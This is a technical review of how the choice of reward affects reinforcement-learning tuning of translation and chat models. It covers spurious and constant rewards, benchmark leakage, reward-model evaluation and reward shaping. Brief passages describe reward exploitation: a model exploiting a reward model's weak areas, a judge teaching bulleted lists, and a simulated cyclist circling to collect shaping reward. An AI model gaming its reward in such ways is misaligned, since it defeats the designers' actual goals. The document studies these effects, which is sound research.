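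In neural translation, Shen and colleagues found that training on BLEU lowered edit rate more than training on edit rate itself, which suggests that a reward doesn't have to be rich to outperform direct training on another metric. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky had already concluded that the best metrics for training are not necessarily the best for evaluation.

Gains from any reward also became harder to get. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, notes that reinforcement learning struggled to improve on stronger systems that used recent network designs and extra machine-translated training data. It adds that one team's BLEU gains did not show up in human evaluation. When the total gain from tuning is small, a difference of a few tenths of a point between two rewards can easily come from something other than the choice of reward.

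With large language models, the source of the candidate translations can matter more than the choice of reward. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, removing human references from the candidates closed the gap between chrF and xCOMET-QE.

For translation out of English, with human references among the candidates, tuning on chrF gave a chrF score of 42.50 and tuning on xCOMET-QE gave 47.69. Both scores are below the untuned model's 49.49, so xCOMET-QE's five-point lead reflects a smaller loss. Without the references, tuning on chrF gave the higher score, 51.11 against 50.67. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen translations, also without references, gave higher chrF when the translations were chosen by chrF, both into English (60.17 against 60.08) and out of it (50.57 against 50.05).

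They then fixed which translation the model had to prefer and used the metric only to pick and check the rejected one. Always preferring the human reference lowered both xCOMET-QE and chrF, with chrF for translation into English falling from 58.53 to 48.75. Always preferring GPT-4's translation gave a chrF score of 60.42, close to the 60.63 and 60.59 reached when the preferred translation was chosen using chrF and xCOMET-QE, respectively. Most of the gain in this experiment apparently came from imitating GPT-4, and most of the damage from how the model learned to prefer human references, with the metric contributing little to either.

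### Constant rewards

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tuned a German-English model by policy gradient on BLEU, which raised its BLEU score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, however bad, BLEU rose to 30.72. Several other reward functions gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84.

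With exact gradients, a constant reward teaches a model nothing. But the team drew one sample at a time and did not centre the reward around zero, so each update made the sampled output more likely. For example, a tabular model might give two words probabilities of 70% and 30%, then receive one update with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. If the model samples the more likely word, which happens 70% of the time, that word's probability rises to 71.2%. If it samples the other word, the more likely word's probability falls to 67.0%. The changes almost cancel on average, but most individual updates sharpen the distribution.

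In practice, training visits each context only a few times, so in most contexts the model assigns more probability to the words it already favored. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. In their BLEU-trained model, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, a measure of the model's uncertainty, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. They suspect that sharper distributions account for part of the BLEU gain.

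They also simulated how well a real reward can teach a model a word it does not yet prefer, using a vocabulary of 30,715 words. The best word had a reward of 2, the ten words the model initially favoured had a reward of 1 unless one of them was the best, and the rest had none. Within 100,000 updates, the best word became the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly changed even after a million updates. Because some words other than the best one earn a partial reward, this is a version of the trap that Shang and colleagues later analysed. In the real model, when the correct word was not the first choice, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

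They also show that when the candidates are samples from the model, minimum risk training does not optimize expected reward exactly, because it rescales the candidates' probabilities to sum to one. Their example has three outputs with probabilities $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ and rewards 1, 0 and 0.5. The expected reward is highest at $\theta=0.25$, but minimum risk training with two samples settles at about 0.295. This lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605, though the two values of $\theta$ can be much further apart in other examples. Minimum risk training on BLEU therefore does not quite optimize expected BLEU directly, so training on another reward might improve BLEU more.

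Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, challenged the claim about constant rewards. They tuned one German-English model on talks like those it had trained on, and another on talks after it had trained on different text. They ran each method three times, with these average BLEU scores:

| Tuning | Familiar kind of text | New kind of text |
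|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On new text, the constant reward made scores worse at the usual learning rate and added only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate. It also sharpened the distribution more than any other method in the comparison, so sharpness alone does not raise BLEU. Training the model on its own translations of the new text gave no real improvement, which rules out exposure to new sentences alone as the explanation.

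The choice of reward mattered much less on familiar text, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer think this explains the earlier finding. Choshen and colleagues had tuned their model on data it had already seen, so it had little left to learn from a reward. The SIMILE study used data its models had seen 200 times, and the effects of a reward are hardest to distinguish from side effects of tuning in this setting.

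On familiar text, the standard deviation between repeated runs was at most 0.11 BLEU. If the SIMILE models varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of up to about 0.16. SIMILE's leads of 0.64, 0.47 and 0.37 points in German, Russian and Turkish would then be hard to attribute to chance, while its 0.22-point lead in Czech would be less certain. On new text, the variation for plain policy gradient was 0.56, larger than every lead except the one in German. The repeated runs used different models, so they are only a rough guide to how much SIMILE's scores would vary.

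The constant-reward result also doesn't explain the reversal by itself. If tuning raises BLEU regardless of the reward, it should raise both models' scores, but the reversal is a difference between those scores. The side effect could explain that difference only if it were stronger under the richer reward. This can happen when a method does not subtract a baseline from the reward. Training on a learned metric whose scores average 0.8 would then sharpen the model's output distribution faster than training on BLEU scores averaging 0.3, much as a higher learning rate would.

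This explanation fails in the SIMILE study because minimum risk training subtracts the average reward of each candidate list. A constant reward would therefore have left only the likelihood loss, which both models shared.

### Random rewards in mathematics

A similar dispute concerns language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 29.1 percentage points, while rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points.

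GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the effects of random rewards should cancel out over many updates. Shao and colleagues trace the gain to clipping, which stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far. With a common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% stops gaining at 2.4%, while a token at 90% never reaches the upper limit because its probability cannot exceed 100%. Both can fall by a fifth before clipping applies. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does often.

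One such habit in this model was writing its reasoning as computer code without running it. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. The same rewards often produced no gain in Llama3 or OLMo2, two other model families.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official or standardized ones. In several cases, the tuned model scored lower than its starting model did when properly evaluated. Better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could have produced the reported gains without training.

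Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the gains come from leaked test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model completed no problem exactly and answered 2% correctly.

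They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. On these problems, rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only raised the model to the score it already had without a chat template (the standard formatting around a prompt).

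Leakage probably does not explain everything. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that spurious training changed scores most on MATH-500 and Minerva-Math. But when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each Minerva problem, it completed only 0.37% exactly, a rate similar to Llama's. The model might have memorized the answers but not the questions, though this measure does not show that.

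The habit of reasoning in code also does not explain every case. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of task, although Llama almost never reasoned in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. It also argues that the training data in its experiments did not overlap with Qwen's.

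The starting model matters in all these accounts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of an OLMo-2 model on identical outputs with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The input also matters. Random token strings led to very different results depending on whether they followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

Noisy rewards allow a finer test, because an experimenter can remove information by degrees. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe how flipping a share of right-or-wrong rewards weakens the signal. If an incorrect answer passes with probability $\rho^+$ and a correct one fails with probability $\rho^-$, the difference in expected reward between them shrinks to

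$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

In one experiment, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions cut $J$ to 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. With half the rewards flipped, $J$ is zero, and the model learned nothing. A coin-toss reward thus helped one Qwen model greatly under GRPO and did nothing for another under PPO. The result at 40% also shows that final scores can mislead, since a badly degraded reward can produce a score within four points of a perfect one's.

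### Controls that would rule this out

Each rival explanation calls for its own control:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Tuning raises the score whatever the reward | Run the same recipe with a constant reward and with a random one |
| The richer reward only breaks ties and spreads the scores | Shuffle its scores among the candidates for each input |
| One reward produces larger updates | Put the rewards on one scale and tune the learning rate for each |
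| One model stopped at a better moment | Choose every model by its validation score on the target metric, and report the full training curves |
| The candidates carry the gain | Give every reward the same candidates, all from the model being tuned |
| The starting score was too low | Find the best prompt and settings for the starting model first |
| The result belongs to one model or one run | Repeat it with other model families and several random seeds |

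Shuffling the richer reward's scores is the most informative control for the reversal. It keeps every score, and therefore the same spread and number of ties, but breaks the link between score and quality. If a model tuned on shuffled SIMILE scores still beat the BLEU-trained model on BLEU, SIMILE's measurement of meaning could not be the cause. If the advantage disappeared, that would rule out drift, but better optimization and better measurement of quality would both remain possible explanations.

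A milder version would use BLEU as the reward and SIMILE only to break ties in BLEU, then compare the results with those from breaking ties at random. Any difference would come from information in SIMILE that BLEU lacks.

Neither Wieting and colleagues nor Ramos and colleagues report training with a constant, random or shuffled reward, and neither group repeated its runs with different seeds. The SIMILE result is more robust than the COMET result, which changed direction with the choice of training data. The BLEU and SIMILE models shared a starting checkpoint, a source of candidates and a likelihood loss, and the model trained on SIMILE scored higher on BLEU in all four languages.

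## Does the best judge of quality make the best reward?

If a richer reward works because it measures quality better, the metric that agrees most closely with human judgments should also train the best model. But that metric may not train the best model if richer rewards work because they are easier to learn from. A metric can rank outputs correctly and still be hard to learn from, because it gives nearly the same score to the outputs a model is likely to produce. Comparing many rewards under the same training recipe can help distinguish these explanations.

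### Eight rewards for one translation model

Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya (2022) compared eight rewards in *Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*. They trained a German-English model on 159,392 sentence pairs from translated talks, tuned a copy on each reward, and scored every copy on all eight. They tuned the copies with policy gradient, using the batch average as the baseline, and a likelihood loss with a weight of 0.3.

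BLEU and chrF measure overlap with the reference, and the other six rewards use BERT or a closely related model. BERTScore matches each token of the output with the most similar one in the reference. Sentence BERT and SimCSE turn each sentence into a single vector and compare the vectors. STS BERT, the reward Yasui and colleagues had used, predicts how similar in meaning people would find two sentences. BERT Regressor and BLEURT predict human ratings of translations.

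The table shows the results alongside each metric's average correlation with human ratings in seven language pairs. The last column gives each model's average rank on the eight metrics, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

| Reward | Correlation with people | BLEU after training | chrF after training | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.73 | 54.27 | 7.75 |
| BLEU | 0.471 | 34.26 | 54.39 | 7.50 |
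| chrF | 0.577 | 33.90 | 54.45 | 4.63 |
| STS BERT | 0.606 | 34.09 | 54.62 | 1.50 |
| Sentence BERT | 0.659 | 33.78 | 54.38 | 6.00 |
| SimCSE | 0.678 | 33.73 | 54.37 | 5.13 |
| BERTScore | 0.759 | 33.96 | 54.48 | 4.00 |
| BERT Regressor | 0.776 | 33.47 | 54.25 | 5.75 |
| BLEURT | 0.856 | 33.85 | 54.44 | 2.38 |

Training on BLEU gave the best BLEU score, so there was no reversal on that metric. On five of the other seven metrics, training on a different reward gave a higher score than training on the metric itself. STS BERT training did so on chrF, BERTScore, Sentence BERT (76.11 against 75.79), and SimCSE (82.52 against 82.25), and BLEURT training did so on BERT Regressor. Only the chrF result is strictly a reversal, because the other four metrics are themselves neural networks and no simpler than the rewards that improved them more.

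Agreement with human judgments predicted these results poorly. Across the eight rewards, its rank correlation with training success, measured by average rank, is 0.33. When success is measured by BLEU score instead, the correlation across the seven rewards other than BLEU is −0.43. STS BERT came first, although five other rewards agree better with human judgments.

The results still give some support to the view that a better judge of quality makes a better reward. BLEURT, the metric that agrees best with people, came second as a reward, and excluding STS BERT raises the first correlation from 0.33 to 0.64. The average rank also counts all eight metrics equally, including those that agree poorly with people. BLEURT training ranked first on both BLEURT and BERT Regressor, the two metrics that agree best with people, but these metrics are closely related, and BLEURT was also the reward used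 in that training. Nobody rated the translations by hand, so we don't know whether STS BERT or BLEURT training produced the better ones. BLEURT's agreement score of 0.856 may also be too high, because Nakatani and colleagues cite the same rating campaign as the source of both its training data and the ratings used to test it.

The experiment also does not establish that STS BERT is easier to learn from, because Nakatani and colleagues measured neither ties nor the spread of scores among candidates. They argue that STS BERT's advantage does not come merely from resembling the other metrics, since its average correlation with them is fairly low. This argument holds for BERTScore, which rose more under STS BERT training than under BLEURT training even though it correlates less with STS BERT (0.64) than with BLEURT (0.81). It is less convincing for Sentence BERT and SimCSE, which correlate with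 STS BERT at 0.79 and 0.77.

A simpler possible explanation is the scale of the rewards. STS BERT scores run from 0 to 5, while several of the other rewards vary within a range of about one. With the likelihood weight fixed at 0.3, a reward on a larger scale has more influence relative to the likelihood loss, and the paper mentions no rescaling.

The differences are small and all come from one dataset. Nakatani and colleagues report no repeated runs or significance tests. They used the software of Kiegeland and Kreutzer, who had found a standard deviation of up to 0.11 BLEU between runs on similar data. The gap of 0.17 BLEU between training on BLEU and training on STS BERT is therefore about what chance would produce. STS BERT's first place on five metrics is weaker evidence than it appears, because all five scores come from a single training run, and a lucky run would raise most of them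 together.

BLEURT training raised BLEU slightly here, from 33.73 to 33.85, but mostly lowered it for Shu and colleagues, who used no likelihood loss. This difference is relevant to the disagreement between the SIMILE and BLEURT studies, and it fits the suggestion that the likelihood loss keeps the wording conventional.

### Reward models for chat

Researchers working on chat models have studied the same question with many more rewards. Engineers train a reward model on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked, and usually judge it by how accurately it ranks new pairs. Training a language model on such rewards is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

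Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, trained T5 models to answer questions, using reward models trained for different lengths of time. The reward models' accuracy on factual correctness ranged from 64% to 77%. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models for all three qualities tested (relevance, factual correctness and completeness) and all three sizes of T5.

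The evidence for this paradox is thin. It comes from one dataset with 3,853 training questions, and the final judges were other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%. Picking the best result from many combinations of reward model and training length also favours lucky runs, which are more likely to come from moderately accurate reward models because there are more of them than highly accurate ones.

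Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine reward models. They put the tuned models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In ratings computed from 12,190 votes, the untuned model scored 1178 and the best tuned model scored 1216. Four of the nine tuned models scored slightly lower than the untuned one, including the one tuned with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

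Frick and colleagues tried many measures of a reward model, and accuracy on human preferences predicted the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the ratings. But the team had picked its reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, and a benchmark predicts little among models that all score well on it.

The training method may explain why accuracy predicted so much here. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. The reward model ranked 16 answers to each prompt. The top answer became the chosen one, and the rank of the rejected one was drawn at random. Training used only the order of the answers, so shrinking all the gaps between scores a thousandfold would have changed nothing. Best-of-n sampling, which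 keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, also uses only the order, whereas policy gradient uses the sizes of the gaps.

If this matters, accuracy should predict best-of-n results better than policy gradient results, and it does. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, and let each in turn play the true reward for the other nine. They measured success as

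$$\frac{J^*(\theta_{\text{proxy}})-J^*(\theta_0)}{J^*(\theta_{\text{true}})-J^*(\theta_0)}$$

where $J^*$ is the expected true reward, $\theta_0$ the untuned model, and the other two the models tuned on the proxy and on the true reward. A value above 1 would be a reversal. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy still gave quite different results.

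Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found a wider difference between best-of-n and PPO. For most prompts in their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-n results. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but all reward models scoring between about 50 and 69 produced about equally good results, provided they suited the model being tuned.

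The methods differ in the size of the gaps, and PPO can also move a model much further from its starting point, towards outputs on which nobody has tested the reward.

### Accuracy that forgives harmless errors

Shang and colleagues tried to repair the accuracy measure with their finding that some reward errors do little harm. Suppose a reward model gives a good answer 0.1 and a worse one 0.3, while the language model's answers to that prompt average 0.5. The order is wrong, but both answers score below average, so policy gradient tends to make both less likely. Harm-aware accuracy therefore does not count the error. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and worse answers $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$, it counts the reward $r$ as right if

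$$\max_k r(x,y_k^-)<\max\bigl\{r(x,y^+),\;\bar V(x)\bigr\}$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average reward of ten answers sampled from the language model. Ordinary accuracy leaves out $\bar V(x)$. A weighted version gives more weight to examples whose answers the model is likely to produce.

The rule also allows a reward to score the best possible answer below average, even though that error matters.

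To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, three runs per combination, using RLOO, a policy gradient method. ArmoRM again served as a proxy for the true reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each of three measures and the rise in true reward. These correlations were calculated from the published scores and rounded because many scores are close together. The first two measures use prompts from the training set, and the third uses RewardBench 2.

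| Language model | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy helps with the two Llama models and makes almost no difference for the others. For Qwen, it hardly differs from ordinary accuracy, probably because the untuned model's answers are so poor that few answers in the test pairs score below that model's average. Weighting by probability does not help consistently.

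The most striking result is that OLMo tended to improve more when trained with reward models that scored worse on RewardBench 2. Its gains all lie between 0.21 and 0.28, so the differences are fairly small, but most repeated runs agreed to within 0.01.

RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 reward models on the training prompts, at 77.8%, but it produced the second-largest gain for the larger Llama model. When a GPT model compared the tuned models' answers with the original model's, the one trained with RM-Gemma-2B did best, winning 76.9% of the time.

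The other, internlm2-1_8b-reward, had an accuracy of 82.8%, slightly above the median. It gave OLMo its largest gain but made the smaller Llama model much worse. The Llama model's true reward fell by 1.95, while every other reward model raised it by at least 0.35. The GPT judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in only 0.9% of cases. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this failure, since this combination had a middling score of 85.0%. A plausible reason is that training led the model to outputs unlike any in the test pairs, which no measure based on a fixed set of pairs can detect.

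### What to measure besides accuracy

The most obvious omission is the size of score differences. *RoboReward* (2026) includes it by measuring accuracy as the average absolute error of the predicted score on new attempts at a task. In simulated robot tasks, the paper reports a strong positive correlation between this accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning. So accuracy can correlate strongly with training results when it reflects the size of errors as well as the order of outputs, though this evidence comes from a setting very different from text.

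How well a reward model works in training also depends on where its errors fall. Wen and colleagues sorted answers by true reward and built test pairs from different parts of the range. Accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor answer better predicted results for best-of-n, while accuracy on pairs of a top and a middling answer better predicted results for PPO, which pushes a model further. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the kinds of prompt where it was weaker predicted the ratings better than its average accuracy, raising the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

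Some reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, so both the reasons and the choice can be checked. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Training a smaller Qwen model with Qwen3-14B as the judge raised its average score on eight tests from 53.9 to 59.1. With RRM-32B as the judge, the reward also kept rising, but the test scores collapsed. On one benchmark, the reasons failed to match the reference explanation in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that prefers the better answer because it contains a bulleted list, for example, will teach a model to write bulleted lists.

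Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched a reference explanation. This stricter score correlated with training results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while plain accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. Much of that difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The published scores of the other six judges give correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide among these six, but it fails on RRM-32B, which harmed training and is the judge an engineer would most want to identify. The stricter score depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which checked the reasons and also wrote the reference explanations.

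A reward model also has to suit the language model and the prompts. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different kind of prompt. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, rewording the test prompts weakened the link between accuracy and PPO results, but taking the test answers from the model being tuned did not reliably strengthen it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for personal preferences, reports higher correlations with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. This suggests that the criteria for judging answers also have to match the intended use.

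A useful test of a reward would therefore use the training prompts and the model to be tuned. It would measure how often the model's likely outputs tie, how far apart their scores are on a common scale, and how accurate the reward is among the best outputs and in the weakest area. The ruined Llama model shows that running this test only once, before training, is not enough, because training changes which of the reward's errors the model encounters. Engineers would need to repeat the test on outputs from a short trial run, with people or an independent metric as the judge.

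## Reward shaping and scoring each word

The rewards compared so far give each finished output a single number. Engineers can also reward each word as the model produces it, which makes the reward denser. A denser reward might be easier to learn from even if it measures nothing new. The theory of reward shaping identifies which rewards engineers can add along the way without changing the goal.

### Extra rewards that leave the best output unchanged

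Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number called a potential, $\Phi$, to each state the learner can be in. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. In text generation the state is the text written so far, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. Let $s_t$ be the first $t$ words of an output with $T$ words. The extra rewards then telescope, because each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

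$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\bigr]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If every finished output has a potential of zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all outputs and so can't change which one is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. An extra reward of any other form may make a worse behaviour optimal, and the designer can't rule this out without knowing more about the environment.

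Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a learner steering a bicycle, with a reward of -1 for each move and 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction, a move forward gets 2 and a move back gets -1. Riding forward and back then gains 1 each time, so repeating this loop forever can earn more than reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 at each position, the move back gets -4 and the loop loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the problem in practice in 1998, when their simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

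The same arithmetic works for a three-word translation. Suppose that "police killed him" scores 1.0 as a finished output and "police kill him" scores 0.6. Suppose also that the potentials of the unfinished texts are 0.3 for "police", 0.7 for "police killed" and 0.4 for "police kill". The empty text and all finished outputs have a potential of zero. Adding the shaping reward to the final score gives:

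| Output | First word | Second word | Third word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| police killed him | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| police kill him | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The sums equal the original scores, and they would even if a potential were misleading. If "police kill" had a potential of 0.9, the second output's rewards would be 0.3, 0.6 and −0.3, which still add up to 0.6.

For policy gradient methods, shaping leaves the expected gradient unchanged, which is a stronger result than the theorem suggests. These methods can score word $t$ by the sum of the rewards from that word onwards, which is $R(y)-\Phi(s_{t-1})$ with shaping. The subtracted potential depends only on the earlier words, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't affect the expected gradient. In the example, this sum is 0.7 for "killed" and 0.3 for "kill" with shaping, and 1.0 and 0.6 without it, so the gap is 0.4 in both cases.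 Shaping can therefore reduce the noise in sampled gradients without changing which words the reward favours.

*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) compared giving the whole BLEU score at the end with rewarding each word by the change in the BLEU of the partial translation. Averaged over at least five runs, the test scores were 27.22 and 27.23 respectively for English-German, 34.46 and 34.47 for English-Chinese, and 24.70 and 24.72 for Chinese-English. Adding a learned baseline also made almost no difference, which is expected if shaping is a kind of baseline. Drawing random samples instead of using beam search had a much larger effect, adding about 0.2 points.

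Shaping can help when a second network has to learn from the rewards. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a critic to predict the final BLEU that each possible next word would lead to, and trained the translation model on those predictions. Rewarding BLEU only at the end of a translation gave the critic little to learn from. Shaping raised the translation model's validation BLEU from 22.61 to 23.16. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for learners that store an estimated value for each action, shaping has the same effect on their updates as starting from different estimates.

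Denser guidance from the critic can also help on the training data but hurt elsewhere. On 153,000 German-English sentence pairs, training on the critic's word-by-word predictions fitted the training data much faster than policy gradient did. But policy gradient with the critic used only as a baseline scored higher on the test set, 22.24 against 21.66, when the model always chose its most likely next word. With more than 12 million English-French pairs, training on the critic's predictions scored higher, 30.85 against 29.83.

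### Why a learned score is not shaping

Ng and colleagues require shaping to add the same total to every finished output for a given source sentence. Replacing BLEU with SIMILE or COMET doesn't meet this requirement, though people sometimes loosely call it shaping. In the Röszke example, moving from BLEU to SIM adds 40 points to the translation that omits the town and 69 to the accurate one, which reverses their ranking.

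The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a model trained on a learned score will achieve the best BLEU. It also can't explain the reversal, since true shaping leaves both the optimum and the expected gradient unchanged. An engineer could keep BLEU as the goal and still get guidance from a learned metric by using that metric as a potential, scoring partial translations with COMET and finished ones with BLEU. However, COMET would then have to score unfinished sentences, which it wasn't trained to do.

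### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, start from the opposite end. They let the reward differ from the designer's goal as much as it likes and ask which reward leads a particular learner to the best result. If $F$ measures success, $E$ is an environment drawn at random and $h$ is everything that happens while the learner trains on reward $r$ in that environment, the optimal reward is

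$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(h)\mid r,E\bigr]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration. The goal itself can be one of those rewards, in which case $r^*$ does at least as well as direct optimization. It can do better because the learner has a limited lifetime and an imperfect method.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its success is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Drinking doesn't count towards this, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards with a standard learning algorithm that would eventually find the best behaviour under any of them. Many rewards led to more eating than any reward based on hunger alone, and all of these penalized thirst. The best reward gave −0.05 when the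 animal was both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was only hungry.

Success peaked when the penalty created a difference of 0.04 between those two states, and only a fairly narrow range around that value beat the best hunger-based reward. Some rewards gave water so much weight that the animal drank too often to eat well.

In a second experiment, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of the animal's life. The best reward function gave credit for opening boxes as well as for eating, so the animal practised on empty boxes and already knew how to open them when the food arrived. With a reward for eating alone, it could learn nothing from the reward until then.

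The reversal fits this framework easily. The learner is a translation model with a fixed starting point and a short period of tuning, and success is its BLEU on new sentences. BLEU need not be the best reward for that learner. But Singh and colleagues searched thousands of candidate rewards, so it is unsurprising that some worked better than rewarding the goal itself. It is a stronger claim that a metric designed for another purpose, such as COMET, will also do so. Only a narrow range of thirst penalties was useful, which is another reason to expect results to depend on details of the reward.

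### BLEU and xCOMET for sentences and words

*Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (journal version 2026) varies both the metric and the density of the reward. Its lead author, Miguel Moura Ramos, also led the 2024 study of training on COMET. The richer metric is xCOMET, which marks the parts of a translation that contain errors and labels each error minor, major or critical. The team converted these labels into a score for each token, using the most severe label when a token overlaps several errors.

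For token-level BLEU, the team used reward shaping, giving each token the change in partial BLEU as its reward, as Wu and colleagues had done. The token rewards from xCOMET are not shaping, because their total differs from one translation to the next and replaces BLEU altogether.

The team first fine-tuned three models on human translations: NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters, and the language models Tower (seven billion) and Gemma (nine billion). It then tuned copies with PPO on each reward. The test sets come from the IWSLT and WMT evaluation campaigns. The BLEU scores were:

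| Model and test set | Fine-tuned only | BLEU, sentence | BLEU, token | xCOMET, sentence | xCOMET, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English-German, WMT18 | 43.07 | 43.31 | 42.90 | 43.09 | 42.63 |
| NLLB, German-English, WMT18 | 45.57 | 45.78 | 45.53 | 45.51 | 45.71 |
| NLLB, English-French, IWSLT2017 | 45.63 | 45.77 | 45.71 | 45.68 | 46.58 |
| NLLB, French-English, IWSLT2017 | 48.65 | 48.76 | 48.56 | 48.62 | 49.06 |
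| NLLB, English-German, WMT24 | 37.92 | 38.54 | 38.53 | 37.88 | 39.42 |
| Tower, English-German, WMT24 | 45.14 | 46.07 | 46.13 | 45.59 | 46.92 |
| Gemma, English-German, WMT24 | 35.19 | 36.34 | 36.63 | 36.16 | 36.90 |

With one reward per sentence, training on xCOMET gave lower BLEU than training on BLEU in all seven comparisons. Another sentence-level reward, the average of xCOMET's severity scores over the tokens, also gave lower BLEU in all seven. This weakens the 2024 result, in which training on sentence-level COMET gave higher BLEU than training on BLEU in 10 of 14 comparisons. On the English-French talks, which both studies used, COMET trailed BLEU by 0.10 points and xCOMET trailed it by 0.09.

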